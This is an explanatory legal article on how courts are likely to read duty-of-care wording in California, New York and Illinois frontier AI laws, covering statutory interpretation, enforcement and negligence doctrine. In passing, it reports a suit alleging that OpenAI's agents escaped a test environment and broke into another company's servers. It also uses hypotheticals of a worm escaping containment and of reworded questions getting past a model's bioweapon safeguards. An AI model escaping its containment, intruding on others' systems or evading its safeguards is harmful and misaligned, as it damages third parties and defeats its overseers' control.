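# How Courts Are Likely to Read Duty-of-Care Language in Frontier AI Laws

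## What frontier AI laws ask for and how courts handle broad wording

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the small number of companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, only states have passed such laws. Legislators had to describe precautions against disasters that have mostly not happened, involving a technology that changes quickly, so they used broad phrases such as "reasonable care", "unreasonable risk" and "foreseeable and material risk". Eventually a judge will have to decide what such a phrase required of a particular company at a particular time. Courts have hardly begun to do this for AI, but they have long done it for railways, factories, drugs and mergers, and how they ruled in those cases is the best evidence of how they will read the AI laws.

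### The four laws

The definitions come mostly from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) arithmetic operations in total, including those the developer uses for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

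Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), the bill would have required developers of large models, and the firms supplying their computing power, to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety policy, called a "frontier AI framework", and requires all frontier developers to report serious safety incidents.

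The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from a policy non-profit. The amended act, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced that text with one that copies California's definitions almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The Illinois law also requires a yearly independent audit, which California and New York do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm alert.

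*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American and international schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do became law. This makes rulings on duty-of-care language a little harder to predict, because the strongest examples of that language are in texts that never took effect. The enacted laws mainly require companies to disclose information and keep their own published promises, and the words "due care" survive only in the legislative findings at the front.

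### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards, and a law can use either to make roads safer. A speed limit of 45 miles per hour is a rule. It sets the limit in advance, so a driver can check the dashboard and a court needs only a reliable measurement. A law that says "drive carefully" is a standard, which leaves a judge to decide afterwards whether 40 was too fast on a wet road beside a school.

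Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, illustrate the standard with a spill on a grocery shop's floor. The shop must take reasonable care in the circumstances rather than mop it up within a fixed time, and what was reasonable on a quiet morning may not be on a crowded afternoon. Frontier AI statutes contain both rules and standards, often in neighbouring lines. The 10^26 figure, the revenue threshold and California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents are rules. The tests of whether a risk was "foreseeable and material" and whether a misleading statement was nonetheless "reasonable under the circumstances" are standards.

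One could give a standard its content by finding out how long shops usually take to clean up, or by asking how long they ought to take. Ordinary people seem to combine the two. Patel and colleagues describe a 2018 survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, who gave more than two hundred people thirteen legal scenarios. He found that their idea of a "reasonable" quantity, such as weeks of delay on a building project, fell between what they thought was average and what they thought was ideal. If jurors think about AI developers in the same way, a company may need to do better than typical industry practice without having to be perfect. This conclusion is extrapolated from building delays and loan rates, though, and nobody has tested it on frontier AI.

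"Unreasonable" also means different things in different fields of law. Antitrust law forbids "unreasonable" restraints of trade, and as Patel and colleagues note, that test is not meant to track what ordinary citizens think of a business practice. A judge who reads "unreasonable" in an AI statute therefore has to decide which body of law the word came from before doing any weighing.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

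Developers owed a duty of care before any frontier AI law existed. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that tort law, the judge-made law of compensation for wrongful injury, gives everyone a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. In its analysis of SB 1047, the California Senate Judiciary Committee also described the state's existing duty of ordinary care, which has long been in the Civil Code.

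Van der Merwe and colleagues use a hypothetical to show the parts of a negligence claim. A company's researchers test how capable its new model is by prompting it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes through a hole in the test environment and damages millions of machines.

The owner of a ruined machine must first show that the company owed a *duty* of care to people like this owner. This is usually easy, since the general duty extends to everyone the activity foreseeably puts at risk. The owner must then prove *breach*, meaning that the company's containment fell below what a reasonable developer would have used. To prove *causation*, the owner must show that the damage would not have happened without the breach and was the sort of damage the company could have foreseen. If the owner proves all this and the loss itself, the court decides the *remedy*, which is normally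 money and sometimes an order to change how the company works.

Many AI claims may fail on causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was.

In a suit under a frontier statute, the text sets the duty. A state attorney general must show that the developer failed to do what the text requires, but may not have to show that anybody was hurt. When a large frontier developer fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework, New York's attorney general will be able to seek a penalty of as much as $1 million the first time and $3 million for every repeat.

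### Who decides, and when

A civil case starts with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's factual allegations and the law they rely on. The defendant usually responds first with a motion to dismiss (a "demurrer" in California's state courts), arguing that even if every alleged fact is true, the law provides no claim. A judge decides the motion alone, without evidence, and the decision is often the first ruling on what a statutory phrase means. Suppose the state accuses a developer of deploying a model without the required report, but the developer only gave the model to an outside laboratory for testing. The claim would be dismissed at this stage because SB 53's definition of "deploy" excludes access given primarily for evaluation.

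If the case proceeds, the two sides exchange documents and question each other's witnesses under oath. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, arguing that the evidence is so one-sided that no reasonable jury could find for the opponent. The judge then interprets the phrase again, this time with the evidence the two sides have gathered.

At trial, the judge tells the jury what "reasonable care" means, usually in general terms, and the jury decides whether the company took it. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect this division of work in suits over misuse of a model by third parties, with a judge deciding whether the suit can go forward and the jury then deciding whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. On appeal, higher judges interpret the phrase afresh but mostly accept the jury's findings of fact if the evidence supports them. Their interpretation binds the courts below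 them.

When a plaintiff seeks only an order to change conduct, not damages, a judge generally decides the facts without a jury. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment, and that the rest can take years or even decades. The first several readings of frontier AI statutes will therefore probably come from trial judges ruling on motions to dismiss, where they assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Companies will probably treat those rulings as the law for some time.

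### How judges read a statute

Judges begin with the *plain meaning* of the words. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers death or serious injury to "more than 50 people", so exactly 50 casualties do not meet the test, even if the line seems arbitrary. Relying on summaries is risky because they can change such details. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, for example, gives the figure as "50 or more".

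A *statutory definition* overrides ordinary usage. Under New York's act, a fall in the value of equity does not count as loss of property, though most investors would call it that if their shares collapsed. A billion-dollar drop in a company's market value after an AI incident therefore cannot by itself reach the act's billion-dollar damage threshold.

When a legislature uses a term with an established *common-law meaning*, one that judges have developed case by case, courts presume that it intended that meaning. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that federal fraud statutes applied only to lies about something important, although their text did not include that condition. The Court reasoned that "defraud" had carried the condition for centuries and that Congress had given no sign of dropping it. By the same reasoning, a legislature that writes "reasonable care" probably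 imports the law of negligence, though clear drafting can override the presumption.

Courts also look at the *surrounding words*. A Florida fisherman threw undersized grouper overboard to get rid of the evidence, and prosecutors charged him under a statute against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object". He won in *Yates v. United States* (2015). The lead opinion reasoned that "tangible object", next to "record" and "document", meant things that store information. Four justices dissented, relying on the dictionary meaning, which includes fish. Dictionary meaning and surrounding words can support opposite readings, and which one a judge considers first sometimes decides the case.

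*Drafting history* is the most contested of them. Some judges consult it only when the text is unclear, and some distrust it altogether. The frontier laws have a good deal of it. Late amendments to SB 1047 replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" with one of "reasonable care". *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, a report from IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, describes this change as a relaxation. Had the bill become law, developers would have cited the change to any judge inclined to demand something like a guarantee. A draft of SB 53 required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and CSIS records that the final text dropped them. A court is therefore unlikely to read an audit requirement into SB 53's looser language about "using third parties".

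Both sides can also quote the legislative history. A developer's lawyers will surely cite the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's description of SB 53 as "very light-touch". The state's lawyers can answer with the finding about due care, which the whole legislature enacted and which a committee's description cannot override.

### The position in December 2026

No published ruling appears to have interpreted the safety duties in any of these laws, mostly because the laws are new. Two of the three enacted statutes are not yet in force. The third is eleven months old, and only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under it. The closest case on appeal concerns a different California law, which requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data, so the appeals court will not be interpreting a duty of care. The developer xAI asked a federal district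 court to block that law, and the court refused. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports the state's argument for upholding the refusal.

States have begun bringing large suits against a frontier developer. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026, alleging negligence and public nuisance, among other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). California sued on 16 November, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another AI company's servers, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its nuisance statute, both much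 older than SB 53 and at least as broad. No court has yet tested the allegations in either case.

A judge who reaches one of these broad clauses will have to take the questions in something like this order:

1. What does the statute actually require, and of whom?
2. Can this plaintiff sue, and whose reading of the words is final?
3. Is the wording clear enough to enforce at all?
4. If the duty is one of reasonable care, what would a reasonable developer have done? Negligence and products liability have the most experience of this.
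5. If the law forbids unreasonable risk, how much risk is too much, and what must the developer do about it? Environmental regulators and courts have argued over this for decades.
6. Have earlier decisions hardened the standard into something closer to a rule, as happened in parts of antitrust?
7. Does the harm, or the threat of it, fit the statute's definition in size, cause and foreseeability?

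## Finding the duty the statute actually imposes

A frontier AI statute can require a developer to act carefully, forbid it to release a dangerous model, or require it to publish a safety policy and follow it. Commentators often call all of these duties of care, but each requires different evidence, and a developer can obey one while breaking another. A judge therefore has to decide which kind of duty a clause imposes before anyone can usefully argue about what "reasonable" means.

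### Three kinds of command

Suppose a developer tests a new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, using the best methods its staff know. They find nothing alarming and release the model. Two months later, an outside researcher discovers a simple way of rewording questions that gets past the safeguards and gets the model to give expert-level instructions.

*SB 1047* (2024), the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, contained a *duty of conduct*. It would have required a developer to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" before release. Under a clause like that, the court examines what the developer's staff did, including which attacks they tried and whether a sensible competitor would have tried rewording the questions. If rewording them was a new technique, the developer probably wins, even though its model turned out to be dangerous.

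The same bill also contained a *risk ban*. A developer could not release a model "if there is an unreasonable risk that" it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Under this ban, the court would examine the model, so even a careful developer could lose. The developer's best argument would be that the court should judge the risk by what anyone could have known on the day of release. That reading would bring the ban close to a duty of conduct, but nothing in the bill settled whether it was correct.

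New York legislators passed a similar ban. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* labels it "strict liability", meaning liability that does not depend on fault. The label is half right, because the wording did not make being careful a defence, but a court would still have had to find the risk unreasonable, which ordinary strict liability does not require.

The enacted laws impose a *publish-and-follow duty*. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. A court would compare the framework with the developer's internal records. If the developer promised in its framework to test against reworded questions and its staff skipped those tests, it has broken the law even if nobody misuses the model. Without that promise, the state could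 not claim that skipping the tests departed from the framework.

The quickest way to tell whether a clause imposes a duty is to start from the penalty section and work back to the provisions it covers. Definitions and findings often contain the most alarming language in a statute, but they don't impose duties by themselves.

### SB 1047: from assurance to care

The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 required a developer's safety protocol to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). The protocol also had to identify tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" of this. The final bill instead required protections that would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model.

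Assurance concerns how confident the developer is entitled to be in the result, while care concerns the developer's effort. In the example of the reworded questions, the researcher's discovery would have been strong evidence under the June wording that the tests were insufficient. The final wording would also have required the state to show that a reasonable developer would have run better tests.

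The risk ban remained after the change, but its wording also became narrower. According to the committee's summary of the June draft, the ban applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" a critical harm. In the final version, it applied if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "will cause or materially enable" one. Even under the narrower wording, a developer that met the softened duty of care could still have broken the ban.

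SB 1047 also gave judges more help with "reasonable care" than any frontier law since. The California Legislature listed four considerations:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk.

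All four were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could not have won just by proving that its protocol matched its competitors', nor the state just by proving a departure from the protocol. A separate clause required developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The list is a reasonable model for anyone drafting a new duty of care, because both sides can see from it what evidence to collect, and courts can still act when a whole industry is careless.

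The penalty for a first violation was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later one. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties were $100 million and $300 million. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also have asked for an injunction, damages and punitive damages.

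### RAISE: before and after March 2026

New York's legislature passed a shorter and in some ways blunter text in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred a large developer from using or releasing a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and required it to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". The safeguards clause mixes the language of a duty of conduct with that of a risk ban. The state would have argued that safeguards that left an unreasonable risk were by definition not appropriate, and developers would have argued that "appropriate" meant appropriate to what they knew. The clause has since been removed, so no court will have to choose between those readings.

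Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it in the new year, an arrangement known in New York as a chapter amendment. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed and replaced the whole article. The new article omits the deployment ban, the safeguards duty, and a clause that let the attorney general seek an injunction for any breach of the safety duties. Its penalty section provides only for monetary penalties, with maximums a tenth of the old ones.

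Summaries of this history can easily mislead. Morrison Foerster's client alert, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, describes changes to who counts as a large developer, the size of the penalties and the start date. It leaves out the end of the deployment ban, which matters more to a court than any of those changes. Cooley's alert reports the end of the ban, but it also says the amendment removed an audit requirement and a section protecting employees. Neither appears in S. 6953-B, the text that the amendment repealed.

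One sentence in the new article still forbids developers to deploy a frontier model in New York, but only if required paperwork is missing. A large frontier developer must keep a current disclosure statement on file, covering matters such as its owners and contact details, and must pay its share of the regulator's costs. The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it lacks a statement.

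The office can also make rules to implement the act, but a future superintendent who tried to use that power to bring back a duty of care would probably fail. The New York State Senate's examples of further requirements all concern reporting and publication. A court would be reluctant to read a power to restrict deployment into that list, especially after legislators had just repealed the restriction.

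### SB 53 and SB 315: a duty to follow one's own policy

SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover. They include how the developer sets the capability thresholds at which it treats a model as potentially catastrophic, what it does when a model crosses one, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read this language narrowly in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the near-final bill. It found that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks".

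SB 1047 also required a written protocol, but a court could have judged that protocol against the bill's separate duty to take reasonable care. The June 2025 version of RAISE similarly required the protocol to describe "reasonable protections". SB 53 has no such standard for judging a developer's framework, so a developer that fully follows a modest framework is in a better legal position than one that mostly follows an ambitious one.

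A developer can also lower its promises. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't require the justification to be a good one. The 30-day window will also eventually lead to litigation over which version applies before the new one is published. If a developer weakens its framework on 1 March, acts on the weaker version on 10 March and publishes it on 25 March, the state can argue that the old version still applied on 10 March, because it was the public one and the act is about transparency. That is the better argument, but the text allows the delay in publishing, and no court has ruled on the question.

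New York's amended act is nearly identical, but it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. A vague paragraph that barely complies with California's law might therefore not comply with New York's.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes the same duty and adds a yearly audit, starting in 2028. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act's framework and transparency requirements, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. Because the audit tests compliance, an auditor could pass a developer whose model is dangerous if the developer did what it promised in its framework.

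Illinois developers will have to produce transparency reports and incident reports during 2027, but they will apparently have no state duty to follow a framework until 1 January 2028. Law firm summaries such as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) give that date as the start of "certain obligations", including the audit. In the text that the Senate sent to the House, the duty to write and follow a framework begins on the same date. LegiScan's bill record, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists no House amendments before the House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0.

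The penalties for Illinois in the table below come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| Text | Main safety duty | Trigger | Enforcer | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Take reasonable care; do not release a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Training or releasing a covered model | California attorney general | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, where there is harm or an imminent threat |
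| RAISE, June 2025 text (repealed) | Use appropriate safeguards; do not deploy at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Deploying a frontier model | New York attorney general | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE, amended March 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | Being a large frontier developer | New York attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 53 (in force) | Publish a framework and follow it | Being a large frontier developer | California attorney general | $1 million per violation |
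| SB 315 (framework and audits from 2028) | Publish a framework and follow it; annual independent audit | Being a large frontier developer | Illinois attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 requires even smaller frontier developers to publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Its penalty section, however, covers only a "large frontier developer", and New York's has the same limit. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold therefore has duties in both states but faces no civil penalty under either penalty section for breaking them.

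### Does any general duty of care survive?

None of the three enacted laws contains a general duty of care. SB 53's penalty section covers four violations: failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with the developer's own framework. It does not list creating a catastrophic risk or failing to take reasonable precautions against one.

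California and New York also have findings on due care. The one in California's SB 53 states an intent "to create more transparency, but collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Given the word "but", the most natural reading is that the legislature was providing transparency and acknowledging that safety also depends on something the act does not provide. A finding can help a court choose between two plausible readings of an operative clause, and SB 53 also instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. But neither the finding nor that instruction can add a command that the act lacks. In Illinois, a separate bill before the General Assembly included the finding, but SB 315 does not. It goes straight from its title to its definitions.

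Brookings' commentary *What is California's AI safety law?* says the law's catastrophic risk standard creates "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". This misdescribes the text. Catastrophic risk is a defined term that sets the subject of the frameworks, reports and statements. The definition does not require anyone to keep the risk below a certain level. Brookings also wrongly reports that frameworks must include independent assessments. They must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, and an honest description could be very short.

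Campaigners for stronger laws read SB 53 as the committee did. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the original RAISE Act because it required reasonable protections and prohibited unreasonable risks. The group thought these provisions would provide recourse against companies that fail to protect the public.

A weaker version of the Brookings claim holds up better. A developer can write an open standard into its own framework, for example by promising to apply "safeguards appropriate to the risk" before each release. The duty to comply with the framework then makes that promise enforceable, and a judge will have to decide what was appropriate. Developers' lawyers can foresee this and will probably replace such phrases with lists of specific steps. The state might also argue that an empty framework is not a "compliant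 document", since the definition calls for protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. That argument should succeed against a sham framework but is much less likely to succeed against one that is merely weak.

### Statements made in good faith

Courts do have to judge reasonableness directly under one part of SB 53. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers are also barred from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Both bans exempt any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". New York and Illinois have the same exception.

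The exception protects a developer only if its statement was both sincere and reasonable. An executive who sincerely announces that a model cannot help with bioweapons, without having looked at the test results, does not meet the second requirement. To decide whether the announcement was reasonable, a court would have to ask what testing the company had done and what a sensible person would have concluded from it. Courts consider similar evidence in negligence cases. They usually require the party relying on an exception to prove that it applies, so the developer would probably have to produce its testing records.

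Some of the change went against developers. In June 2025 New York's legislators had prohibited only "knowingly" false or materially misleading statements, though they also covered omissions. Under the amended act, a false statement made honestly but carelessly can be a violation. The clause still covers only what developers choose to say, so a company that tests badly but publishes an accurate account of its testing has not misled anyone.

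### What a court can infer from a deletion

A developer accused of breaking one of these laws through carelessness will point out that legislators had a proposed duty of care before them and left it out. The strength of that argument depends on how they left it out.

New York is the strongest case. Legislators enacted and then repealed a risk-based deployment ban, and courts generally presume that an amendment is meant to change the law. The Supreme Court applied that presumption to Congress in *Stone v. INS* (1995), and New York courts have a similar rule. A judge is very unlikely to read the ban back into the amended RAISE Act.

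California's legislative history is less clear. In *Rich v. State Board of Optometry* (1965), a California appeals court treated the legislature's removal of a provision from a bill as highly persuasive evidence that the final act should not be read to include it. That reasoning applies to clauses cut from SB 53 itself, such as the audit requirement. But SB 1047 was a different bill, and the legislature passed it with the duty of care intact. The governor vetoed it, objecting mainly in his veto message that it covered models according to their size and cost, regardless of how they were used. In *Dyna-Med v. Fair Employment and Housing Commission* (1987), the California Supreme Court wrote that unpassed bills have "little value" as evidence of legislative intent, so the better argument against finding a duty of care in SB 53 is that the statute doesn't contain those words.

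Even a strong inference from a deleted clause answers only a narrow question. Legislators may delete a clause because they dislike it, a governor insists, they want to match another state, or they think existing law already covers the point. New York's amendment also removed language that had protected developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amendment removed two limits on causation along with the ban. These deletions together are hard to read as a considered decision that developers need not be careful.

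Both states also enacted clauses preserving duties under other law. SB 53's obligations are "cumulative", and the act does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". If someone injured by a model sues for ordinary negligence, the developer may argue that California considered a duty of reasonable care for AI and rejected it. The preservation clause should defeat that argument. California declined to enact a new statutory duty with its own penalties, which left the existing common-law duty in place.

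### Where open standards are still on the table

At least one bill pending in Congress uses an open-ended standard. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with a text dated 22 July. The bill borrows the state laws' publish-and-follow duty and would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. It also adds a test of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

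This differs from reasonable care in a way that favours developers of useful models. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $100 billion and its expected catastrophic losses $10 billion, and a $1 million filter would halve those losses. Under reasonable care, a developer that left out the filter would look negligent, because spending $1 million would have cut expected losses by $5 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, the model passes with or without the filter, because its expected benefits exceed its expected losses. Outside verifiers, not judges, would also be the first to apply the test. The Commerce Department would license private organisations to assess "very large" developers, defined as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It could revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved fell short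 of the standard.

Other proposals rely on liability to injured people. In September 2026, senators from both parties pressed for federal AI liability legislation. An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer for defective design or failure to warn. Both claims usually depend on what precautions were reasonable, so judges could draw on a large body of case law.

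The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, chose strict liability for the model bill it published in July 2026. If a computer worm escaped from a company and ruined someone's machine, an owner suing under strict liability would have to prove that the worm caused the damage, but not that the company's containment was poor. The company could not defend itself by showing that its containment was excellent.

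## Working out who can sue and whose interpretation counts

A judge could encounter the phrase "foreseeable and material risk" in a state's suit for penalties, a consumer-protection claim, an injured person's negligence case or a dismissed safety researcher's claim of retaliation. The question to decide would differ in each. In the penalty suit, the judge would decide whether the developer broke the act. In the negligence case, the judge would decide whether breaking the act shows carelessness, and in the retaliation case, only whether the researcher had good reason to believe the developer broke it.

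### Suits that only an attorney general can bring

In California, a civil penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General", according to AGORA's database copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's *§ 1427. Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars courts from reading the act "to establish, authorize or create a private right of action". Illinois also gives its attorney general exclusive authority to enforce its act, according to the law firm Clark Hill.

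One office in each state therefore chooses which penalty cases judges see. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. A new unit will probably start with cases it is unlikely to lose, such as a missing report or a plainly broken promise, and leave arguments about what counts as "material" for later. If those cases settle, no court will rule on what the words mean.

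Private plaintiffs sometimes argue that a statute implies a right to sue that it doesn't mention. A casino card dealer tried this in *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), relying on a section of California's Labor Code about tips. The California Supreme Court found no clear sign that the legislature wanted workers to sue under that section, so it ruled that the dealer couldn't. It added that the dealer might still have an ordinary claim for conversion, the civil counterpart of theft. Similarly, someone injured by a frontier model can't sue under SB 53, but they can sue for negligence and use the act as evidence.

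SB 53 does let one group of private individuals sue, namely employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if they had "reasonable cause to believe" it existed. Once an employee proves that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A case like this could easily be the first in which a judge interprets "catastrophic risk". But a win for the employee would not help the attorney general much in a later penalty suit, because it would show only that a sensible specialist could have read the act that way. New York's act has no whistleblower protections, as the law firm Davis Polk notes.

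### Borrowing SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Under the "unlawful" part, a court can treat a violation of almost any other law as a violation of the UCL. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private company sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to children, although the criminal statute against those sales gave private parties no right to sue.

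*Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) set the main limit on UCL claims. A phone company was selling handsets below cost to win subscribers, and rival sellers sued. The court held that a plaintiff cannot use the UCL to attack conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted, or to bring a claim that another statute actually bars. It also distinguished permitting conduct from merely failing to forbid it. A developer that skips a test it never promised to run has not broken SB 53, so a UCL claim has no violation of that act to borrow. But SB 53 doesn't clearly permit skipping the test either, so the state could still call the omission "unfair". That word is vaguer, and the court in *Cel-Tech* defined it only for disputes between competitors.

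Whether a private plaintiff can borrow SB 53 is a closer question. Developers will argue that the phrase "only by the Attorney General" bars the claim. They can cite *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), in which the California Supreme Court confirmed that policyholders may not use the UCL to revive claims under an insurance statute that the court had already closed to private suits. Plaintiffs can cite *Rose v. Bank of America*, decided the same day, in which the court let customers borrow a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under it. The court relied partly on the fact that Congress had left consistent state laws in place.

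SB 53 looks more like the law in *Rose*. The word "only" restricts who can recover the act's civil penalty, which a private UCL plaintiff wouldn't be seeking, and a separate clause preserves existing remedies. California's legislature expressly blocked borrowing in its 2018 consumer privacy act, which provides that nothing in it may serve as the basis for a private claim under any other law. SB 53 has no such sentence. A court will probably allow the borrowing, though developers have a respectable argument based on *Zhang*.

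Even then, few private plaintiffs would qualify. Since voters approved Proposition 64 in 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property as a result of the violation. Suppose a developer breaks a promise in its framework to keep test models off the internet, and one of them damages a hospital's servers. The hospital can sue because it has lost money, but it could probably get only an order against future violations. The UCL doesn't provide damages, and the court explained in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003) that restitution returns only money or property in which the plaintiff had an ownership interest. If the hospital never paid the developer anything, it would have nothing to recover as restitution.

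Public prosecutors don't need to have lost anything to sue under the UCL. The attorney general, district attorneys and the city attorneys of the largest cities can seek up to $2,500 for each violation. These penalties could reach the smaller frontier developers that SB 53's penalty section leaves out. A district attorney could argue that a small developer's failure to publish a transparency report is "unlawful" even if SB 53 doesn't punish it. *Cel-Tech* supports that argument, because leaving a violation unpunished doesn't permit it. California used the UCL in its November suit against OpenAI.

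New York's general consumer statute is less useful to private plaintiffs. Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment*, a law firm's blog post, reports that the governor recently expanded the statute to cover unfair as well as deceptive practices, but on the understanding that private people could sue only over deception. The attorney general can also use Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law to seek an injunction against repeated or persistent illegality in business. Legislators removed the injunction clause from the RAISE Act, but the New York State Senate's *§ 1424. Duties and obligations* (2026) preserves remedies under existing law, so she could probably still get an injunction against a developer that repeatedly ignored its framework.

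### Using a broken statute to prove negligence

In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a driver hit a buggy travelling at night without the lights the law required. New York's highest court held that leaving off the lights was negligence in itself, or negligence per se, so the jury could not decide that a careful person might have done the same. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe the general approach this way: violating a protective statute is powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence.

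California's version is section 669 of the Evidence Code. A court presumes that the defendant was careless if:

- the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation;
- the violation caused the death or injury;
- the injury came from the kind of event the law was designed to prevent;
- the injured person belonged to the class of people the law was designed to protect.

The jury usually decides the first two, and the judge decides the last two. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done.

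The English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874) is the classic example of the kind-of-harm test. A shipowner broke a law requiring pens for animals on deck, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the law was meant to stop disease from spreading between animals, so the plaintiff lost.

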